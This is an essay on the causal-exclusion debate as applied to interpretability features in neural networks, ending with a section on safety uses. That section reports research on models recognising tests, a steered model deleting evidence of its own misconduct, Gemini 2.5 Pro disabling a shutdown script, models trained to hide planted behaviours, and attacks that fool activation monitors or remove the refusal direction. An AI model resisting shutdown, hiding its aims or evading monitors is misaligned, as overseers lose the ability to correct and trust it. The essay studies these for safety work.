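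List and Menzies recognise that the result depends on which situations count as similar, and they defend a broad choice by appeal to ordinary causal judgments. In an example of David Lewis's, a letter of recommendation gets one candidate a job, so a rival moves to a distant city, marries there and has descendants. Without the letter, one of those descendants would never have lived or died. Yet people hesitate to say that the letter caused the death, because countless small changes would have broken the chain. List and Menzies suggest that scientists in the special sciences likewise expect a causal claim to hold across different realizers. This is reasonable, but it means exclusion is a matter of fact only after someone has settled which alternatives count. For a network, a defensible choice is the set of states that its ordinary inputs produce.

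### Swapping the realizer

Most patching experiments change a feature to see whether the output changes. To test realization-insensitivity, a researcher keeps the feature the same and changes its realizer:

1. Choose a base input and a source input that agree on the feature but have different activations.
2. Copy the realizer from the source into the run on the base input, and check that the feature's value has not changed.
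3. See whether the output stays the same.
4. Repeat with a source input that disagrees on the feature, to check that the output can change at all.

In the small network, if the second pair match, copying (0, 1) over (1, 0) leaves the output at 0.01 and the answer at "no". If the second pair differ, the output stays at 0 and the answer stays "yes". This is because the next layer's weights make it depend only on the sum of the two units, which is 1 in both states. The added output does change, from 1 to 0.

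The result also depends on how finely the researcher describes the effect. With inputs from 0 to 3, the states (1, 0) and (3, 0) both mean that the first pair differs. If the second pair matches, the outputs are 0.01 and 0.03, but the answer is "no" both times. The feature therefore passes the test for the answer but fails it for the exact output.

Woodward's *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) develops a similar condition, conditional irrelevance: the lower-level details matter to the effect, but once the higher-level variable's value is given, further variation in them makes no difference. This condition doesn't rule out the realizer as a cause. Woodward's earlier *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014) defends a treatment of exclusion that differs in some respects from List and Menzies's. Under his revised conditions on interventions, "the first pair differs" and the state (1, 0) can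 both count as causes of the answer.

The test is harder to run on a direction such as "spider", because the rest of the activation also encodes the question. One could take a second prompt that asks about a spider's legs in other words, copy its activation into the first run, and reset the amount of "spider" to its value in the first run. If the answer changed, something else in the activation would also be affecting it, but this could be a legitimate difference between the prompts rather than a flaw in the feature.

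Several experiments come close to this test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on a same-or-different task, in which two inputs could agree on whether the first pair match while having quite different activations. Interchanges between such inputs are realizer swaps. The best rotation for both equality relations had an interchange accuracy of 1.00, so if the tested pairs included inputs that agreed, as a random sample would, almost all of those swaps must have left the answer unchanged. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps across a whole network.

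Anthropic's experiment on unspoken intermediates is the nearest equivalent for directions in a large language model. When the researchers held the lens directions at their original values, swapping the rest of an intermediate's feature rarely produced the answer that fits the replacement. This suggests that the rest mattered little once the lens directions were fixed. But the researchers counted only changes to that answer, so the swap may sometimes have changed the original answer to something else. They also swapped only the part of the remaining activation associated with the intermediate.

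A variable can pass the test before the network has computed it. BERT's ninth layer matched the variable "the first word entails the second" perfectly, although the layer apparently stored the two words side by side. Different pairs of words with the same relation led to the same answer, presumably because later layers worked out the relation. The relation met List and Menzies's conditions for making a difference to the answer, but this doesn't show that BERT represented it at that layer.

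In *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, Shapiro thinks that Woodward, List and Menzies were right to adopt interventionism but went wrong by taking up questions about multiple realization. The test that he and Sober propose requires only that common causes be held fixed. Under this test, a feature that failed the realizer swap could still be a cause, because the rest of the activation could affect the output too.

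### Whether causes must be proportional

Stephen Yablo's proportionality constraint (1992) is a precursor of difference-making. Suppose something has a general property F and a more specific version of it, H. F screens off H from an effect if the effect would still have occurred with F but without H. Roughly, Yablo counts F as proportional to the effect if F screens off all its more specific versions and no more general property screens off F. "The first pair differs" screens off (1, 0), because the answer would still have been "no" with (0, 1). The more general "the first pair has some relation" does not screen off "the first pair differs", because the answer would have been "yes" with a matching pair.

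Proportionality rules out too much if every cause must satisfy it. Socrates drank hemlock and died. He would also have died if he had eaten the leaves, so under this requirement "drinking hemlock" is too specific and only "consuming hemlock" could be the cause. Bontly, Shapiro and Sober, McDonnell, and Weslake have raised objections of this kind. The spider experiment raises the same problem. If the network had represented a scorpion, the right answer would still have been 8, so the proportional cause would be "an animal with eight legs". But the network computed "spider" and used it to find the number, so it would be odd to conclude that "spider" did not cause the answer.

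McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that causal claims carry an implicit range of alternatives. If the only alternative to drinking hemlock is not drinking it, drinking is proportional to the death. "Spider" is also proportional to the answer if the only alternative is "ant". Opponents answer that people agree about these examples without filling in the alternatives, and McDonald replies that listeners fill them in using ordinary conversational conventions. But this reply makes the truth of "spider caused the answer" depend on what the speaker has in mind, which is a serious drawback if the claim is supposed to be about the network. Others treat proportionality only as a guide to good causal explanations, which avoids the problem but gives no reason to deny that realizers are causes.

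Proportionality also may not favour high-level causes. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, starts from the fact that interventionism accepts almost anything with at least two values as a variable. On Woodward's 2003 account, a better explanation answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Low-level explanations answer more of these, so the account doesn't favour high-level ones. Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality, which was supposed to change that, can't choose between levels.

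Her counterexample uses the pigeon that pecks at red and a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Every change in this variable changes whether the pigeon pecks, so it is as proportional as a variable with the values red and not red. Similarly, in the small network, if a variable takes only the values (1, 0) and (0, 0), the answer changes exactly when the variable does, provided the second pair match. An experiment that patches between one clean prompt and one corrupted prompt also compares only two states, so its success can't show whether the feature or the particular state better describes the cause.

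McDonald proposes that a variable's values must cover every relevant possibility, which rules out scarlet and cyan unless the pigeon could see no other colours. In a network, this means testing many inputs that realize the feature in different ways. Franklin-Hall argues that a requirement of this kind favours explanations so abstract that they are almost empty. For example, a variable that records whether the layer is in a state that leads to "no" covers every case and always matches the answer, but it explains nothing. She also argues that balancing coverage against stability (how well a causal relation holds up when conditions change) doesn't solve the problem.

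Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need further limits on which variables are acceptable. Interpretability researchers can draw some of these limits from the network itself. The sum of the first two hidden units is an acceptable variable because the weights of the next layer compute it. The variable "leads to 'no'" only restates the outcome. These limits come from how the network computes, not from interventionism, so they support her conclusion.

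### Production and what people find intuitive

Kim could reject the whole discussion of difference-making, because he thinks of causation as production, in which a cause generates its effect, for example through a continuous physical process connecting the two. He considered production "a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". If he is right, an experiment showing that the output depends on a feature does not yet show that the feature causes the output.

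Production accounts for preemption better than dependence does. A simple test of dependence would suggest that GPT-2's Name Mover heads hardly matter, because backup heads take over when researchers remove the Name Movers. A production theorist can still call the Name Movers the cause, since they write the right name to the output in the intact network. List and Menzies exclude such cases from their account.

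Production is hard to define. List and Menzies complain that Kim follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in treating it as a primitive notion, which neither explains. If it means only that the effect would follow under many different conditions, the man's contraceptive pill counts as producing his not being pregnant. If it means a physical process that carries something like energy, charges moving through a chip are better candidates for the cause than features or activations, which are both numbers, so the physical reading gives no reason to prefer activations to features.

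Kim also claimed that his argument rests on "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested this claim in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* with people recruited online in the United States. Participants read about an invented plant, the yorgi, that damages the arteries of lizards that eat it, or about an invented kind of rock. In one version, all yorgis are made of the same kind of molecule. In the other, some are made of heavy molecules that crack the arteries and others of sharp molecules that tear them. Participants then said whether a particular yorgi caused the damage because it was a yorgi or because of its molecules.

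In the first experiment, 52 of the 68 participants agreed that the plant or rock was nothing more than an assemblage of its particles. When they had to choose one answer, most of these 52 chose the particles if there was only one kind, but showed no significant preference if there were two. Multiple realization made them more willing to call the higher-level kind a cause, whereas it should have made them less willing if they shared Kim's intuition.

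The second experiment added the option that both answers were true and varied the wording of the question. For the cases with two kinds of particle, the table shows the answers of participants who accepted that the plant or rock was nothing more than its particles.

| Wording of the question | Particles only | Higher-level kind only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the difference | 22.6% | 22.6% | 54.8% |
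| Caused | 10.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% |
| Physically produced | 12.9% | 9.7% | 77.4% |

Most people saw no competition between the levels, even when the question was about physical production. List and Menzies's view also attracted only a minority, though people chose the higher-level kind alone more often when there were two kinds of particle than when there was one. Blanchard and colleagues note that intuitions can't settle which view is right, and a question containing "because" may partly measure what people find a good explanation. But the results weaken Kim's claim that the ban on overdetermination is obvious. Someone who says that "spider" and the activation both caused an answer is speaking as most of these participants did.

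### What no swap can decide

Baumgartner asks whether any experiment could distinguish a higher-level cause from an epiphenomenon, which accompanies the real cause but has no effects of its own. Two causal diagrams of a network might both show the activation at one layer causing the activation at the next and determining the amount of "spider", while only one has an extra arrow from "spider" to the next activation. Their predictions differ only for an experiment that changes the amount of "spider" while holding the first layer's activation fixed, which is impossible because that activation determines the amount of "spider".

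The realizer swap holds the feature fixed and changes the activation, so it can't show whether a feature that passes the test is something over and above its realizer. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lead to the same answer. List and Menzies would cite this as evidence that "the first pair differs" is the cause. An identity theorist would say that the two states share the component that the next layer reads. An epiphenomenalist would say that each state causes the answer by itself and that the weights happen to treat the two alike. All three would have predicted the result from the weights. The swap can still show that a claim about a feature is wrong, such as the claim that "the first pair differs" controls the added output.

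Woodward's revised definition always selects the diagram with the extra arrow, since it counts the feature as a cause whenever a suitable change in the feature goes with a change in the effect. Baumgartner says this could be read either as a claim that higher-level epiphenomena of this kind never exist, which would beg the question against anyone who thinks that some do, or as a convention for drawing diagrams. If it is a convention, one of using as few arrows as possible would be just as good and would always leave the feature out. Even with the extra arrow, the feature has little independence, because it acts directly only on the first physical effect outside its realizer. A feature at layer 20 could have its own influence on layer 21, but its influence on every later layer would run through the same activations as before.

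Woodward considers the question ill-posed, because if no possible manipulation distinguishes the two diagrams, they represent the same causal structure. Someone who thinks causation is more than manipulability won't accept this, and may still suspect that one diagram is true of the human mind and the other false. That suspicion is harder to support in a network, where both sides can compute every number in every run, including runs with any patch, and would agree about all of them.

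## Whether safety uses need features to be real causes

Both sides of the exclusion debate would predict the same result from any patch, so the debate can matter to safety researchers only if one of their methods depends on features being distinct causes. These researchers use features to monitor models, steer them during tests, look for hidden aims, remove unwanted behaviours and explain decisions. Some of these uses require only that changing a feature changes the model's behaviour, while others require that the network itself uses the feature as a step in its computation.

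### Monitoring with a probe

A monitor doesn't even need features that change the model's behavior when altered. A probe that flags dangerous requests only reads the activations, so it works as long as its output correlates with danger, much as a barometer's reading correlates with storms.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well ordinary linear probes and probes built from dictionary features detected harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. A harmful request still counted as harmful if a jailbreak got the model to comply. They added jailbreaks to some requests, and to others they added instructions that made harmful text harmless, such as asking how many words it contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and instructions that weren't in the training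 data.

The linear probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, scoring 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 in the new conditions, where guessing would score 0.5. The best single dictionary feature could not fit even the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features fit the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did worse than the linear probe when the conditions changed.

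Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that if dictionary features approximate the concepts that the network uses, a probe restricted to a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The result doesn't refute this reasoning, because the dictionary may not contain those concepts. It does lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar examples and 0.048 lower in the new conditions.

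The dictionary was more useful for checking the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two kinds of request, because only the harmless requests included questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned them too, scored well on similar data and failed elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods can also expose such patterns. Dictionary probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods brought no consistent gain. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing once dictionaries were compared with a strong enough simple method.

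### Steering a model that recognises a test

A safety test is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often could. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that recognising the tests partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which reports the model's safety testing, describes how researchers used steering to try to measure the effect of recognising a test on the model's behaviour. They subtracted directions associated with this recognition, then ran scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Some directions were dictionary features, and others were differences between paired sentences, such as one describing an AI talking with a user and one describing an AI being tested.

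| Scenarios | Replies that mentioned testing, unsteered | Misaligned acts, unsteered | Misaligned acts, most effective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the directions produced misaligned acts at rates of 1–5% or zero on the first set. Ten random dictionary features, scaled to the same size, produced none. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the first set and over 40% of the second without any steering.

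These results show that steering along the directions can affect misbehaviour in some scenarios, but the testers wanted to know how the model would act if it thought the situation was real. For that, the steered state has to resemble the model's state in a real situation, and the steering must not have damaged anything else. Anthropic considers several ways this could fail. The directions might mix recognition of a test with ethical concern, although the sentence pairs mention nothing good or bad. Steering might also impair the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the assistant could delete evidence of its own misconduct without leaving a log. The unsteered model refused without mentioning a test, but the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether to do so. Unsteered misbehaviour usually includes such reasoning.

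The researchers therefore looked for the same relationship in unsteered runs. They took ten replies to each of the 100 prompts from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among the replies that didn't mention testing, the activity of the test-related features predicted misbehaviour only weakly. It was an even weaker predictor when measured on the prompts alone. This is some evidence that these features affect how the model behaves, but they account for only a small part of the variation in misbehaviour.

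A later model gave similar results. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, subtracting the direction that contrasts testing with conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The other directions and the random controls had much smaller effects. The model mainly cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Anthropic suggests that the model might misbehave more in real use than in tests. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it also suggests that wondering about a test may simply be how the model recognises misuse. The model would then also do this in real use, so the steered rate would overstate how often it misbehaves there. Mowshowitz thinks this should be easy to test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also reports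 that steering increased cooperation with misuse and had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

An auditor can use a feature as a clue and confirm what it suggests by other means, so the feature need not be a cause. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of dictionary features.

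Testing one model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model by talking to it and using whatever tools the researchers had provided. It ended with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

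With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on the models trained on demonstrations. On models with stronger training against confession, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the investigator do worse. Steering towards "honesty" lowered success across all models to 22.3%.

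Some of these failures come from the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that exposed accurate clues did not always help, because the investigator underused the tools, couldn't tell the clues from noise, or failed to turn the clues into a guess. How the researchers planted the behaviour also matters. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the more readily a model stated its planted bias, the more often an auditor without access to activations found it (correlation 0.79). A tool's success on models of this kind is therefore weak evidence about a model that acquired a hidden aim in ordinary training.

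Auditors need more from a feature when they use it to interpret an act they have already seen. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) says that the model sometimes acts recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these acts are transgressive. The claim about awareness is true only if the features represent transgression and not just, say, texts in which people get into trouble. Even then, only an intervention could help to show whether the awareness influenced the act.

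### Editing out a behaviour

The best place to edit a network may not be where it stores the information. Hase and colleagues (2023) showed that the layer where patching located a fact did not predict the best layer to edit when changing that fact. The new pathways that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described could explain this.

An edit that works through a new pathway would be harmless if the aim were only to change the output on the prompts tested. In safety work the behaviour has to stay away on other prompts too, and an edit that leaves the original mechanism in place gives less reason to expect that. An edit can also suppress one sign of a problem without removing the problem. In *AuditBench*, training models not to confess sharply reduced how often they admitted to their hidden behaviours, but all of them still showed those behaviours more strongly than the original Llama model did. A developer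 who measured only confessions would have thought that the problem had shrunk.

Removing the refusal direction worked on new requests, although that edit removed a safeguard. This doesn't guarantee that the edit would still work after further training, or that it changed nothing else. A behaviour can also continue after a real cause is removed if another part of the network takes over, as GPT-2's backup heads did.

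### Explaining one decision

Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application, and the applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe methods that answer this by finding changes to the input that would have produced the outcome the person wanted. Other methods fit a simple model to the program's behaviour around one case to show which parts of the input mattered most. Neither kind of method looks for features inside the network, and Kästner and Crook accept that such methods can be enough to explain particular decisions.

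Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires more than identifying which part of an input led to an output, because overseers must anticipate how a system will respond to inputs that nobody has tried. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows which part of the image led to the answer but doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable. Kästner and Crook connect their argument to the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to understand those systems' capacities and limitations.

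Explaining a decision by an internal feature is a stronger claim than explaining it by the input. If a bank says that its program refused a loan because it represented the applicant as unemployed, the program must have used that feature in that run. It isn't enough that changing the feature can change the program's decisions. The bank could rerun the case with the feature removed and see whether the decision changed. An unchanged decision would not show that the feature was unused, though, because a backup mechanism might have taken over.

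### Whether doing better than the alternatives is enough

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging methods by how well they do on a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and keep a complicated one only if it does better. The team says it learned this from its own work on dictionaries. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstructed activations, but could not say how useful a smaller error was. The essay also reports that dictionary features did not beat ordinary steering vectors on the test-awareness problem.

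The team applied this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes resisted shutdown by disabling the script that would turn it off. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they added an instruction that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They changed only the prompt and did not investigate further.

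The essay acknowledges that its approach can fail when a task stops tracking the goal, and it recommends checking for this regularly. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that plans its deception without saying so. The essay also reads too much into one good result. It says that steering revealed misalignment in Sonnet 4.5 at a rate of roughly 8%, but that is the highest rate that any direction produced on one set of scenarios. A commenter objects that asking researchers to justify every project by its near-term impact steers them away from fundamental discoveries. The team agrees that part of the field should pursue open-ended science.

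Joshi and colleagues accept that methods should be useful, but argue that success on one task doesn't show where else a method will work. They say researchers should state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they mean and which explanations their evidence doesn't distinguish between. They point to probes that detect a concept accurately but whose directions steer unreliably, and to circuits that account for a behaviour on the test prompts but are brittle when the inputs change. A stronger version of this reply would say that, in new situations, we can rely only on steps the network itself uses.

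The evidence doesn't support the stronger version. DeepMind's linear probe kept working on unfamiliar jailbreaks even though nobody had shown that the network uses the probe's direction. Doing well on a benchmark isn't enough either, since the tools that read activations helped on one kind of model in *AuditBench* and failed on others. Pragmatists can fairly reply that a larger benchmark revealed this failure. But a benchmark can reveal failures only in conditions that someone has thought to include, and some of the most important conditions can't be included. For example, developers can't directly test how a model behaves when it is certain that nobody is testing it.

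Evidence that the network uses a feature is most valuable in such cases, because it gives a reason to expect the feature to keep working as long as the network computes the answer the same way. It isn't a guarantee, because the network may compute the answer differently on new inputs.

### Behaviours that a network can produce in several ways

Some safety researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from multiple realization:

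1. A safety claim about a feature often has the form "if this feature is inactive, the model isn't doing the dangerous thing".
2. A network can do the same dangerous thing by way of many different internal states.
3. So the feature can be inactive while the model does it.

In the exclusion debate, multiple realization usually counts in favour of higher-level causes. In safety uses, many different features could produce the same behaviour, which is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

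Bailey and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence for the second premise. They tested monitors that read activations, including linear probes, more complex probes, sparse autoencoders and detectors of unusual states. They then searched for additions to a prompt that would make the model produce harmful content while its activations looked harmless to the monitor. The monitors' detection rates fell close to zero, but the attacks still produced harmful content more than 90% of the time. In a further experiment, they retrained the monitor after each attack, using all the attacks so far, and still found a new way past it more than 70 times.

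These attacks searched for ways to fool a particular monitor, which an ordinary user's request doesn't do. In the repeated contest, the attacker also inserted lists of numbers where word representations would normally go, and someone who can only type text to a model can't do that. But other attacks in the study evaded the monitors using text alone, so the monitors can fail in states that text inputs produce.

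A monitor can track a step the network uses and still miss harmful behaviour. Suppose the network normally relies on a "harmful request" feature to decide whether to refuse. A probe that reads this feature would track a real step, but an attacker could still suppress the feature and get a harmful answer. The strings that suppress the refusal direction seem to do something similar. To rule out the behaviour, a monitor would have to read a state that the network needs to produce it. The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found suggests that such states may be uncommon.

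Despite this argument, an active feature can be a good reason to look more closely, and Bailey and colleagues' results don't make such an alarm less credible. They do weaken the conclusion that a model is safe because its monitor raises no alarm. How much they weaken it depends on the behaviour, since a model may have only a few internal ways to produce some behaviours. Researchers can look for other ways by suppressing a feature and then searching, as hard as an attacker would, for inputs that still produce the behaviour.

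### Where the exclusion argument could matter

Even if Kim is right that features never cause anything, probes and steering would be unaffected. Probes only read activations, and nobody can steer a feature without setting its realizer. Auditors and editors would run the same controls and worry about the same backup mechanisms and changes in conditions whether or not they accepted Kim's argument. It does matter in practice whether a feature's effect depends on how the network realizes it, but researchers can test that by swapping realizers.

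Only the explanation of a decision might need rewording. If Kim is right, "the program refused because it represented you as unemployed" is strictly false, and the true cause is the activation that realized the representation. But the applicant could still learn that the program would have approved the loan if the feature had been absent, and contest the decision on that basis.
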